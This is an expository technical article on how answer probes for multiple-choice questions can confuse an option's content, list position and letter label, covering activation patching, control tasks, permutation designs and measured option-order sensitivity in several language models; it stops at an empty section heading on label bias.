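# Option order and answer labels in probes of multiple-choice answers

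## Multiple-choice prompts, answer probes and option bias

An answer probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model to predict which option of a multiple-choice question the model will pick. It usually has four outputs, named A, B, C and D. What an output of "C" means depends on the layout of the question, and a very easy question is enough to show why. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, use a prompt with the sentence "This object is white", a question about the object's colour, and four options:

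| Slot | Label | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| first | A | white |
| second | B | grey |
| third | C | black |
| fourth | D | brown |

The prompt ends with the word "Answer", a colon and an opening bracket, so the next token (a word or piece of a word) should be a letter. The question deliberately requires no knowledge. An earlier version of the task named real objects, such as bananas, and Wong and colleagues removed the names because a model may have the colour of bananas stored in its weights.

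Even so, answering takes two steps. The model has to pick a content, white, and then name the label beside it, A. It can succeed at one step and fail at the other. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), who built the earlier version, first tested every model in their study on prompts that listed no options, and all of them produced the right colour word every time. Some of the same models then did badly on the lettered version, so they lacked the ability to work with lettered options.

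The table's columns are content, slot and label. The *content* is the text of an option, the *slot* is its place in the list, and the *label* is the symbol printed beside it. In the standard format, the first slot is always labelled A, the second B, and so on, so moving "white" to the third slot also changes its label to C. A probe with classes A to D, trained on thousands of such prompts, may therefore have learned to detect "the third one" or "the one called C", and its accuracy would be the same in both cases. Content is easier to rule out, provided the questions are varied enough that the texts in the third slot share only their slot and label. In a set built from ten colours, like this one, a probe could use the text itself if black happened to be the right answer more often in the third slot than elsewhere. To separate slot from label, an experimenter has to change one without the other.

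The ambiguity matters because researchers use answer probes to argue that a model has chosen its answer before stating it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, train probes with classes A to D on two large reasoning models and conclude that, on easy questions, the models reach their final answer well before the written reasoning reveals it. They chose multiple-choice questions partly because four fixed classes spare them from decoding the meaning of the answer. But a model may settle on a colour, a place in the list and a letter at different times. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, object more generally to inferring a decision from a probe's results. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a probe may recover an answer which the model's own output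 does not yet favour.

### The residual stream, probes and baselines

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised a useful way to picture this. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the *residual stream*. It does no processing of its own, and the layers communicate through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

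$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

leaving out a normalisation step. Here $h_0$ is the vector the token starts with. $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the attention part of layer $k$, which brings in information from other tokens, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the part that works on each token alone. It takes as its input $h'_k$, the stream just after the attention part has added its output.

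There is one such vector for every token at every layer, so an experimenter must choose a *read position*, the token at which to take the activations. This choice limits what a probe can find. Attention copies information only forward, so the vector at the final bracket can hold information about options many tokens back, but the activations at the end of the second option cannot depend on the third.

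A *linear probe* is about the simplest classifier one can attach to these vectors:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b)$$

For a four-way answer probe, $W$ has four rows, one per class. Multiplying a row by the activation and adding the class's constant from $b$ gives that class a score, and the softmax turns the four scores into probabilities. The researcher runs the model on many prompts, stores the activations, fits $W$ and $b$ so that the output matches a chosen *target*, and then measures accuracy on prompts not used for fitting. Fitting the probe does not change the language model. The target may be the correct option or the option the model picks. These are the same on questions the model gets right, and some experiments keep only those questions.

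Probes need to be tested on held-out prompts, because a probe with many parameters could fit its training prompts very well without having found anything general. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, is 4,096 numbers wide, so a four-way probe has 16,388 adjustable parameters. Wong and colleagues train their probes on ARC-Easy, a collection of school science questions that supplies 2,365 questions with four options.

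A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline for comparison. With four equally common classes, *chance* is 25%. If the classes are uneven, the right comparison is the *majority baseline*, the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the activations and always outputs the most common class. For example, if a model answers A on 40% of the questions, a probe trained to predict the model's answer can reach 40% by always outputting A. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews some stricter comparisons. One is to train the same probe on activations from a network with random weights, from which a probe can still decode a surprising amount. Another is Hewitt and Liang's control task, which replaces the targets with random ones that the probe can only learn by memorising. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real targets minus its accuracy on the random ones.

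These are good checks on whether a probe has found something in the activations, but they don't distinguish a probe that detects slots from one that detects labels. A probe that detects slots perfectly but doesn't detect letters at all would pass every check.

### Decoding a variable and using it

Even if a probe predicts the answer from some layer well above every baseline, the model may not rely on what the probe found. Belinkov explains that the probe is trained after the model, on stored activations, and that the procedure never tests whether the model's output depends on the property the probe predicts. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or the probe may have learned something that is only correlated with the target.

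This happens in practice. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and breaks it down into features with a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. So part of what the probe relied on had little effect on the model's outputs.

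Activations can also affect a prediction when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes could decode the count from the tokens that cover the objects, but swapping those tokens' activations between images did not change the prediction. In middle layers, swapping the same tokens' activations flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count from them. A weak probe result is therefore poor evidence that a location does not affect the prediction.

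The swap in that experiment is *activation patching*, the usual way to test whether an activation affects the output. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation affects which city the model names. Repeating this across layers and tokens maps where the difference between the two prompts affects the output.

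The direction of the copying affects the conclusion. Copying an activation from a prompt the model handles correctly into a corrupted one tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results, for instance when two parts of the network perform the same function and either is sufficient. Barez and colleagues describe a narrower variant that copies only the part of the activation that lies along the probe's own directions. This tests the probe's finding separately from whatever else the vector contains.

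Patching can only locate information that differs between the two prompts. If the correct text is first in one prompt and third in the other, with the letters in their usual order, the prompts differ in both the slot and the label of the right answer. A successful patch shows that the activation affects the choice, but not whether it does so by representing the slot or the label. Probes have the same ambiguity when the prompts use this standard format.

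### Symbol binding and two kinds of bias

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) compares two ways of giving a model multiple-choice questions. In the older way, which the paper calls cloze prompting, the options never appear together in the prompt. The researcher scores each candidate answer separately as a continuation of the question and takes the most probable one, so an answer can lose simply because its wording is unusual. The other way is the format in the table above, where the prompt lists all the options with letters and the model outputs one letter. This takes a single run of the model instead of at least one per option, but it only works if the model can associate each option with its symbol, an ability the paper named *multiple choice symbol binding*.

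Their test for good symbol binding is whether a model gives the same answer when the options are reordered, as people generally do. GPT-3 failed this test on a question whose options were pizza, lollipop and French beans. It chose A (pizza), and when the order was reversed it still chose A, which was now French beans.

To put a number on this, Robinson and colleagues present a question in every possible order while the letters stay put. With $n$ options there are $n!$ orderings. For each one they record which content the model picks, by way of its letter, and then they find the content it picks most often. The *proportion of plurality agreement* is that content's share of the orderings:

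$$\mathrm{PPA} = \frac{\text{number of orderings in which the model picks its most frequent content}}{n!}$$

The score for a dataset is the average over its questions. Here are the six orderings of the food question for two made-up models. The first always answers A. The second picks pizza unless pizza comes last, in which case it answers A.

| Contents under A, B, C | Always answers A | Picks pizza unless it comes last |
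| --- | --- | --- |
| pizza, lollipop, French beans | pizza | pizza |
| pizza, French beans, lollipop | pizza | pizza |
| lollipop, pizza, French beans | lollipop | pizza |
| French beans, pizza, lollipop | French beans | pizza |
| lollipop, French beans, pizza | lollipop | lollipop |
| French beans, lollipop, pizza | French beans | French beans |

The first model picks each content twice, so its agreement is 2/6, or one third. The second picks pizza four times and scores 4/6. A model that chose pizza every time would score 1 even if pizza were the wrong answer, since the measure does not depend on correctness. Robinson and colleagues give $1/n$ as the baseline, which is the lowest possible score because some content must be chosen in at least $1/n$ of the orderings. A model that guessed at random each time would usually score somewhat higher.

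Their results are old, but they show how widely symbol binding varied among earlier models. They used 100 four-option science questions from the OpenBookQA dataset, with 24 orderings each. Codex and the largest InstructGPT model, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, were very stable across orderings. GPT-3 did about half as well. GPT-2, a version of GPT-2 trained on code, and a smaller InstructGPT model all scored near the minimum of 25%. Accuracy also differed. On the full set of 500 questions, Codex got 83.0% with lettered options and 65.6% with the best form of cloze prompting, while GPT-3 got 41.4% with letters and 57.4% without. The lettered format seriously understated what a model with weak symbol binding could do.

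A low score can also have more than one cause. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, distinguish a model that cannot identify the correct content from one that can but outputs a symbol it is biased towards. In their example of the second case, the correct text moves from B to C and the model still answers B. They call this selection bias and attribute it to weak symbol binding.

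Two biases could explain that example. The model may prefer the letter B, which is a *label bias* (a preference for an option because of its symbol), or it may prefer whatever comes second, which is a *slot bias* (a preference for an option because of its place in the list). The agreement score cannot separate them, because the test reorders the contents but leaves every letter in its usual place. In the table above, the column for the model that always answers A would look the same for a model that always takes the first option, whatever its letter.

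## How permuting options separates content, slot and label

The layout of a lettered question depends on which slot each option's text goes into and which label each slot carries. The map $\sigma$ takes contents to slots, and $\lambda$ takes slots to labels, so the label beside a content $c$ is $\lambda(\sigma(c))$. In the white-object prompt, $\sigma(\text{white})$ is the first slot and $\lambda(\text{first})$ is A.

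In the standard format only $\sigma$ ever changes. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, also shuffled the letters, which changes $\lambda$. There are three basic rearrangements:

- A *content shuffle* changes $\sigma$ and keeps $\lambda$. The texts move and the letters still run A, B, C, D down the page.
- *Relabelling* keeps $\sigma$ and changes $\lambda$. The texts stay where they are and get different letters.
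- *Moving options with their labels* changes both maps, in such a way that $\lambda(\sigma(c))$ stays the same for every content. Each text takes its letter with it.

Here is what they do to the white-object prompt when the shuffle moves every text two places down, with texts that fall off the bottom going back to the top:

| Slot | Original | Content shuffle | Relabelling | Options moved with their labels |
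| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first | A white | A black | C white | C black |
| second | B grey | B brown | D grey | D brown |
| third | C black | C white | A black | A white |
| fourth | D brown | D grey | B brown | B grey |

*Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives all three arrangements from a single random shuffle, as this table does. One applies the shuffle to both positions and letters. Another leaves the options in place and gives each the letter it would have received in the shuffle. The third moves the options but keeps each one's original letter.

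### What each code does under each rearrangement

Suppose the model picks white in all four versions, and that some activation depends on this choice in only one way. Call it a content code if it depends only on the text of the chosen option, a slot code if it depends only on the slot, and a label code if it depends only on the label. The codes then take these values:

| Code | Original | Content shuffle | Relabelling | Options moved with their labels |
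| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| content | white | white | white | white |
| slot | first | third | first | third |
| label | A | C | C | A |

No column of the table separates all three codes by whether the value changed. The slot and label codes both change under a content shuffle, the content and slot codes both stay the same under relabelling, and the content and label codes both stay the same when options move with their labels.

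Any two columns are enough to tell the three codes apart, though. A content code never changes, so the two columns only need to separate slot from label. With a content shuffle and relabelling, a label code changes under both, while a slot code changes only under the shuffle. With a content shuffle and moving options with their labels, a slot code changes under both, while a label code changes only under the shuffle. With relabelling and moving options with their labels, relabelling changes only the label code, and moving the options changes only the slot code.

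That last pair, which omits the content shuffle, can also detect an activation that encodes slot and label together. Such an activation changes under all three rearrangements. An experimenter who ran only the content shuffle and relabelling would see two changes and mistake it for a label code. No pure code changes under both rearrangements in the last pair, so an experimenter who sees both changes there can conclude that the activation is a mixture.

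A probe also outputs a particular class, which is more informative than whether something changed, so a single prompt can separate the codes. When white is in the third slot and has the letter B, a probe trained on standard prompts will output C if it detects slots and B if it detects labels. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that look inside language models, uses a version of this with new letters. In one of its questions, the right answer, pink, is fourth and has the letter D. In the altered prompt, pink is third and the letters are E, Z, F and L, so the right letter is F. Mueller and colleagues built these prompts for patching. An A-to-D probe has no class for F, so permuting the usual four letters is better for probes.

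If the new letters are random, the chosen option keeps its old letter in a quarter of the prompts. A perfect slot probe therefore scores 100% against the slot and 25% against the new label, and a perfect label probe does the reverse. Wong and colleagues score a trained probe against both targets on the same relabelled prompts, so the two scores can be compared directly.

### Why a shared four-way probe cannot have content as its class

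The table's content row is of no use for a probe with the classes A to D, because none of those classes means "white". In a set of science questions, class C contains every question on which the model picked the third option, and the texts of those options have nothing in common.

Suppose the activation held only the text of the chosen option, with nothing about its slot or label. If the model sees one question in four orders, with the chosen text once under each letter, the activation is the same each time. However good the probe is, it then predicts the same letter each time and is right in exactly one order out of four, which is chance accuracy (25%). *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) proves the two-way version for a different problem, decoding the path that a model did not take. If a decoder's inputs are identical in two prompts whose correct targets differ, it can be right in at most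 one of them.

So when a four-way probe scores well above 25% over such a set of orders, the activations must contain information about slot or label, or enough information about the list for the probe to compute one of them. The model may well represent the content too, but this probe's output can't show whether it does. Wong and colleagues write that their probe tracks a winner in "content space", but its target is what they call the content position, which is a slot.

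One way round the problem is to score each option separately. The experimenter takes an activation $r_o$ at the end of each option $o$ and trains a single yes-or-no probe to predict whether the model will pick it:

$$s(o) = w^\top r_o + b, \qquad \hat{o} = \arg\max_o s(o)$$

"Picked" means the same thing in every question, so the probe can use the same weights for all of them. After a content shuffle, the high score should move with the text. Since three of every four options are not picked, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 75% of the time. Wong and colleagues therefore also check whether the highest of the four scores belongs to the option the model chose.

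A score that moves with the text can still come from superficial features, such as length or careful wording, if correct options tend to have them. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal multiple-choice questions, makes the general point that permutation deals with position bias but not with content that is recognisable on its own. A probe at the end of the fourth option may also output "picked" by elimination, because the activation there can depend on all four options and none of the first three fitted. Sion encountered a related problem, where knowing the chosen candidate was enough to work out the target.

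The other approach is to use a task whose contents recur. In Mueller and colleagues' colour questions, the right colour appears in a random place among three wrong ones drawn from a set of eleven. With so few colours, a probe can have one class per colour. An experimenter could then train separate probes for colour, slot and label on the same activations, with both maps randomised so that no target predicts another. The training split has only 110 questions, about ten per colour, so the colour probe would need more data.

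In colour questions, the prompt states the object's colour before it lists any options, so a probe that detects "white" may be detecting that statement. Wong and colleagues raise the same worry about their own colour results, which is one reason they also use science questions.

### Cyclic orders and all orders

Running every four-option question in all 24 orders is expensive, and most experiments use the four *cyclic* orders, in which the list rotates like a wheel. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, number the $K$ options and slots from 0 and define rotation $s$ by

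$$\pi_s(j) = (j + s) \bmod K$$

where $\pi_s(j)$ is the slot of content $j$. For a fixed content, each value of $s$ from 0 to $K-1$ gives a different slot, so over the $K$ rotations every content visits every slot exactly once. Ok and colleagues call a set of orders with this property *balanced*: every content appears in every slot equally often. The set of all 24 orders is balanced too.

Balance controls how often a text appears in each slot, but not which texts are next to each other. In the rotations of the white-object list, grey comes directly after white in three of the four orders, and black never does. The reversed list isn't among the rotations. A model can therefore give the same answer under every rotation but a different one when the list is reversed. This is why Ok and colleagues treat the share of questions whose answer changes under rotation as a lower bound on the share that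 would change under all orders. The 24 possible orders fall into six families of four rotations each, and testing one family doesn't measure the differences between families. When Teng and colleagues averaged a model's probabilities over the rotations, one shuffle still changed 2.3 to 3.0% of the answers.

Even a balanced set of orders requires many runs when the list of options is long. *Maya a1* (2026), which tests the order sensitivity of a model built for making choices, rotates lists of up to five options, but for questions with twelve it draws six random orders and reuses them for every item. Six orders can't put each of the twelve options in every slot. Ok and colleagues show that when the set of orders is unbalanced, even a model that picks the same option regardless of order can appear biased toward some slots.

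Rotating the texts under fixed letters still leaves slot and label tied together. To untie them, rotate the letters as well. Shift the contents by $s$ and the letters by $t$, so that

$$\text{slot}(j) = (j+s) \bmod 4, \qquad \text{label}(j) = (j+s+t) \bmod 4$$

where label 0 is A, label 1 is B and so on. The sixteen pairs of $s$ and $t$ put every content once in every combination of slot and label. Setting $t=0$ gives the content shuffles, $s=0$ gives the relabellings, and $t=-s$ moves the options with their labels. Crossing all orders of the texts with all orders of the letters would take 576 prompts per question.

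### A choice that follows the content, and a preference that does not

The table of codes describes a model that picks white every time. Real models don't always pick the same content, as GPT-3's answers to the food question showed. In an example from Ok and colleagues, a small model, Phi-3-mini, is asked "Which type of energy does a radiator give off?" with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. It answers A under all four rotations, and so picks heat, then electrical, then solar, then light. Ok and colleagues call such a change of content a *flip*. The model still gave heat between 32% and 44% of the probability in the three rotated versions.

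If the model picks A in every order, the predictions reverse, because the slot and label of its choice stay fixed while the content changes. Suppose an experimenter recorded "heat" once and reused it as the target in all four orders. A probe that detects the model's real answer would output A four times and get marked wrong three times. Someone looking only for changes would see a constant output while the texts moved, and might call it a content code. So the experimenter has to record the model's answer again under every order, and apply the table only where the chosen content stays the same.

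The answer should also be the label with the highest probability, not a random draw from the model's distribution, because random draws would cause some of the flips. Some commercial systems can give a different answer even when the identical prompt is repeated. Teng and colleagues measured rates of 1.3% for one such system and 0.7% for another.

Mueller and colleagues filter questions more strictly, dropping any that the model gets wrong in the original or in any altered version used in the experiment. The remaining cases are easy to interpret, but the filter can remove many questions, because unfamiliar letters can be hard for a model. On the colour task, random letters reduce accuracy from 100% to 52% for Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a very small model, and to 70% for Gemma-2 2B. The filter therefore selects questions on which symbol binding worked. The table of codes doesn't require correct answers,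 since a question on which the model picks the same wrong text in every order would work just as well.

A probe can have a fixed preference too. If a model often picks the first option, a probe trained on its answers may learn to output A whenever the activation is unclear. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* has a neat test for this. Suppose a model's choices don't depend on what the options say, and let $q_j$ be how often it picks slot $j$. When the right answer is in slot $j$, its accuracy is just $q_j$. The four accuracies, one for each placement of the right answer, must then add up to

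$$q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4 = 1$$

whatever the shape of the preference. The study gave models the options without the question. For one model the accuracies added up to 1.427, so it was getting something from the texts. For Amazon's Nova Pro the sum was 1.085, an average of 27.1%, which the study could not distinguish from chance.

The same sum works for an answer probe. The test uses questions on which the model chooses the same content in every order. It puts that content in each slot in turn and adds up the rates at which the probe outputs the matching class. A probe with only a fixed preference gets a total of 1, even if it outputs A every time, while a probe that always follows the chosen option gets 4. With standard letters, the total still doesn't show whether the probe follows the option's slot or its label.

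How often a model picks each letter is a poor guide to how many stable questions there are. Let $FL$ be the share of questions that flip under the rotations, and let $g$ be the distribution over letters of the answers to those questions. A question that doesn't flip contributes one answer to each letter, because its chosen text visits every slot once. The distribution over all answers is therefore

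$$f = (1 - FL)\cdot\tfrac{1}{K} + FL \cdot g$$

Ok and colleagues subtract $1/K$ from both sides and get $\mathrm{std}(f) = FL \cdot \mathrm{std}(g)$, where std is the standard deviation across letters. The unevenness of the answers is therefore the share of questions that flip multiplied by how strongly the answers to those questions favor particular letters.

Two made-up models answer four-option questions, and both choose A 40% of the time. In the first, 20% of questions flip and all their answers are A, so the share of A is $0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 1 = 40\%$. In the second, 80% of questions flip and 43.75% of their answers are A, so the share is $0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.8 \times 0.4375 = 40\%$. The majority baseline for a probe is the same for both models, but the table of codes applies to 80% of the first model's questions and only 20% of the second's.

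### Shuffling a training set and re-testing a question

"Shuffling the options" can mean two procedures with different purposes. An experimenter can give each training question one random option order, as Teng and colleagues do when they train language models to choose. The experimenter can also reorder the options of a question the model has already answered and ask it again.

Randomly ordering the options in a training set evens out how often each slot holds the right answer. If the right answer was C too often in the original data, it no longer is, so a probe gains little by always outputting C. But each question appears only once, so the data can't be used to check whether an output would have followed its option to a new slot. Training on shuffled orders doesn't guarantee that it will. Teng and colleagues' models still changed around 6% of their answers when re-tested after three passes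 through such data.

Randomizing the option order in the training set also can't separate slot from label, however large the set is. With $\lambda$ fixed, the targets "third slot" and "letter C" are the same on every prompt. Two probes, one trained on each target from the same starting point, would end up with identical weights.

Varying the labels fixes this, but what the experiment tests depends on whether the labels vary in training or only at test. Wong and colleagues train the probe on standard prompts, freeze it, and relabel only the test prompts, which tests what that particular probe relied on. Randomising the labels in the training prompts as well, and training separate probes for slot and label, tests what a probe *could* decode at that read position. The results can differ because an activation may hold both slot and label, in which case both of the separate probes will succeed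 even if the frozen probe relied on only one of them.

All versions of a question belong in the same data split, whichever procedure an experimenter uses. Putting the 2,365 four-option questions from ARC-Easy in all 24 orders produces 56,760 prompts but no new questions. If the radiator question is in the training data in one order and in the test data in another, a probe that scores options separately could memorise that "heat" is a good answer to it. The probe would then appear to follow the content to a new slot. To prevent this, Wong and colleagues group their splits by question for the per-option probe.

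### Control targets

Rearranged prompts test what a probe's output follows, while control targets test how much of its score it could have got in some simpler way. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes for parts of speech such as noun and verb. Their control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer did about as well on the real task, at 97.3%, but got 92.8% on the random one, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

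The random tags work as a control because the same words appear in both training and test data. A random letter for each science question would be useless if no question appeared in both sets, since no probe could do better than chance on the test questions. The control has to use something that recurs in both, such as a slot, a label or a colour.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, do this for position. They let a model reason in writing, copy the activation from each token of the reasoning into a second run that must answer immediately, and record whether that run gets the right answer. Their probe predicts this outcome from the activation. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the token is.

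Two controls use the same kind of probe and the same data splits as the real task. The *origin control* gives all activations at a token position the same random target. The *within-position control* shuffles the real targets among the questions at each position, which keeps the position's true success rate but breaks the link between targets and questions. The probes' scores are AUROCs, where AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random success higher than a random failure, and 0.5 is chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 25 tasks, the real probe got 0.836, the origin control 0.615 and the within-position control 0.552. Knowing the position therefore helps a little, but most of the probe's performance comes from something else.

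The within-position control is easy to adapt to probes that score options separately. It shuffles the "picked" and "not picked" targets among all the first-slot options, across every question, and does the same for each of the other slots. A probe that has only learned that first options are popular will do about as well on the shuffled targets as on the real ones.

For the colour task, a control closer to Hewitt and Liang's is to assign each of the eleven colours a fixed random letter, regardless of the order or labels in the prompt, and train a four-way probe to predict the letter assigned to the chosen colour. If the probe succeeds on new questions, a four-way probe at that read position can use colour, so any imbalance between colours and slots in the real data could let the real probe predict the slot from the colour.

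*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a network with random weights, so a control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe's ability to memorise. This suits the colour control, which tests whether the activation contains the colour. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixed random targets can create a fairly trivial task unlike the real one. Shuffling real targets within a slot is less open to this objection because it preserves how often the model picks each slot. In standard prompts, however, the first slot is always labelled A, so this shuffle controls for slot alone only if the prompts vary the labels.

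## Models' answers when labels and slots are moved one at a time

A probe trained to predict a model's answer is affected by anything that changes that answer, so before interpreting the probe, it helps to know how often each rearrangement of labels or slots changes the answer.

### Labels alone and slots alone

Teng and colleagues measured this for all three rearrangements on two mid-sized open models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B, with written reasoning switched off. Their 2,521 questions come from five sets with between 2 and 20 options. Typical tasks are matching a bank customer's message to one of 20 intents, or choosing which element of a web page to use next. Each model answered every question in its original form and again after one shuffle. These are the shares of answers that changed to a different content, averaged over the five sets:

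| Rearrangement | What moves | Gemma | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relabelling | labels | 9.1% | 14.0% |
| Options moved with their labels | slots | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| Content shuffle | both | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Relabelling the options changed a substantial share of these models' answers, which would not happen if they had only a slot bias. Moving the options with their labels changed more answers, which would not happen if they had only a label bias.

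For Qwen, the first two rows sum to 36.7%, but moving slots and labels together changed only 20.0% of answers. One likely reason is that the same closely balanced questions change answers under either rearrangement. Another is that the first two rearrangements put the letters out of order (C, D, A, B, for example), while moving slots and labels together keeps them in the usual order. Lists with out-of-order letters are rare, so some of the changed answers may come from failures of symbol binding rather than a preference for any slot or letter. That could also be why moving the slots alone changed slightly more answers than moving both. The comparison between the first two rows is fairer because the letters are out of order in both.

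The relabelling row matters for any test that trains a probe on standard prompts and then changes the letters. Relabelling leaves the texts in their slots, so whenever Qwen picks a different text it also picks a different slot. A slot probe that perfectly predicted Qwen's choice on the relabelled prompt would therefore disagree with the slot Qwen chose on the original prompt 14% of the time.

### What training on shuffled orders leaves behind

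Teng and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on 9,100 questions, putting the options in a new random order for each. After training, relabelling changed 5.4% of Gemma's answers and 3.8% of Qwen's. Moving the options with their labels still changed 8.4% and 6.8% after three passes through the data, more than the roughly 6% that changed under a content shuffle.

They conclude that training does not teach the models to ignore position. A slot effect does remain after training, but it shrank almost as much as the label effect. For Qwen, the share of answers that changed fell by about 70% when slots moved and 73% when labels moved. For Gemma, the falls were 30% and 41%. Moving slots still changed more answers than moving labels, mainly because it had changed more before training. The training data always had its letters in the usual order, so the improvement under relabelling can't come from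 practice with scrambled letters.

Some kinds of question stayed very sensitive to option order. In a task that asks which of two headlines drew more clicks, swapping the headlines changed 22% of the trained Gemma's answers and 30% of the trained Qwen's. The trained Gemma answered 80.4% of questions correctly in their original order, but only 74.9% correctly in every rotation of the options. For the trained Qwen, the figures were 77.9% and 69.6%.

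Sorting the options alphabetically makes the answer independent of their original order, because the model always receives the same list. The answer can still depend on the sort order, however. Sorting from Z to A instead of A to Z changed 7.2% of the trained Gemma's answers and 8.5% of Qwen's.

Training on the task itself doesn't eliminate the effect of option order either. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, tested two other fine-tuned models, Torchcast 12B and Kev 9B, whose training data included the banking messages. Shuffling the 20 intents once still changed 11.7% of Torchcast's answers and 7.0% of Kev's.

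### Rearranging the options a model has ruled out

Huang and colleagues ran an experiment whose results are hard to explain by a fixed bias, the natural explanation for all these changes. Under a fixed bias, each slot or letter gets a constant bonus, which decides close questions.

They first found out which options the model took seriously. For each option $o$, they showed the model the question and that option alone, asked whether it was the correct answer, and computed

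$$f(o) = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

A softmax over these scores gives a distribution that can't depend on the order, because the model never sees the list. The 600 questions were banking messages and newsgroup posts. With 20 options, the top three held 99.9% of the probability on more than four fifths of the questions. Huang and colleagues call these three the candidates. They then returned to the ordinary lettered list and shuffled either the three candidates among their own slots or the other 17 options among theirs. In the second case, every candidate kept its slot and letter.

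| What they shuffled | Gemma | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the three candidates | 7.2% | 14.0% |
| the other 17 options | 6.0% | 15.3% |
| all 20 options | 11.0% | 17.8% |

Rearranging options that the model had practically ruled out changed about as many answers as rearranging the serious contenders.

To see why a fixed bias doesn't predict this, write the score of a content $c$ in the list as

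$$\text{score}(c) = u(c) + a(\text{slot of } c) + b(\text{label of } c)$$

where $u$ is how well the text fits the question, $a$ is the slot bias and $b$ is the label bias. When only the other 17 options move, all three terms stay the same for every candidate. If heat beat light before the shuffle, it must beat light afterwards, however large $a$ and $b$ are.

This argument has a gap, because a ruled-out option could win by moving into a strongly favoured slot or lose by moving out of one. A fixed bias can explain some flips between a candidate and a ruled-out option, but none between two candidates. In the full shuffles, both answers were candidates in about 70% of Gemma's flips on each task. For Qwen, the share was 80% on newsgroup posts but only 43% on banking messages. If the partial shuffle produced a similar mix, fixed biases can't explain all the flips, though the evidence for this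 is weaker for Qwen on banking messages.

Teng and colleagues also added an irrelevant option to the end of the list, which left every other option's slot and letter unchanged. In 2 to 3% of cases, the answer still changed from one of the original options to another. So the advantage an option gets from its place depends partly on what else is in the list. A probe that reads the final token may pick up these effects too.

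Flips were also much more common when the model was unsure. For Qwen, a full shuffle changed more than a third of answers when the top option had less than 80% of the probability in the one-at-a-time test, but 7% when it had at least 99.9%. The letter probabilities showed far less of this uncertainty, with the top letter averaging between 93% and 99.5% across the same groups. Uncertainty also increased with the number of options. On banking messages, Qwen's flip rate rose from 4.7% with two options to 17.0% with twenty.

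### An answer that stays at A

The radiator question from Ok and colleagues, which Phi-3-mini answered with A in every rotation, shows what a fixed bias can do in a single case. They give the probabilities for the three rotations in which the right answer, heat, was not at A:

| Rotation | Content at A | Letter of heat | Probability of A | Probability of heat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | heat | A | – | – |
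| 1 | electrical | B | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 2 | solar | C | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 3 | light | D | 0.68 | 0.32 |

In each rotated version, heat and the option at A share practically all the probability, leaving at most about 1% for the other two. Solar, for example, gets at most 1% at D in rotation 1, against 44% for heat, but 56% at A in rotation 2. Its odds against heat therefore rise at least 56-fold, from at most 1:44 to better than even. Heat gets clearly more probability than any other option that is not at A, but the model's bias towards A is just strong enough to overcome that advantage.

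A constant bonus for A explains all the results here, unlike in the 20-option experiment. But shuffling the content always leaves A in the first slot, so the bonus could come from either the letter or the slot.

Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that flips concentrate on questions like this one, where the two leading options have similar probabilities. The gap between those two probabilities, measured in the original order, separated questions that flipped from those that didn't with a median AUROC of 0.85. Models that were more accurate on a benchmark flipped much less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95.

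### Label bias and the PriDe correction

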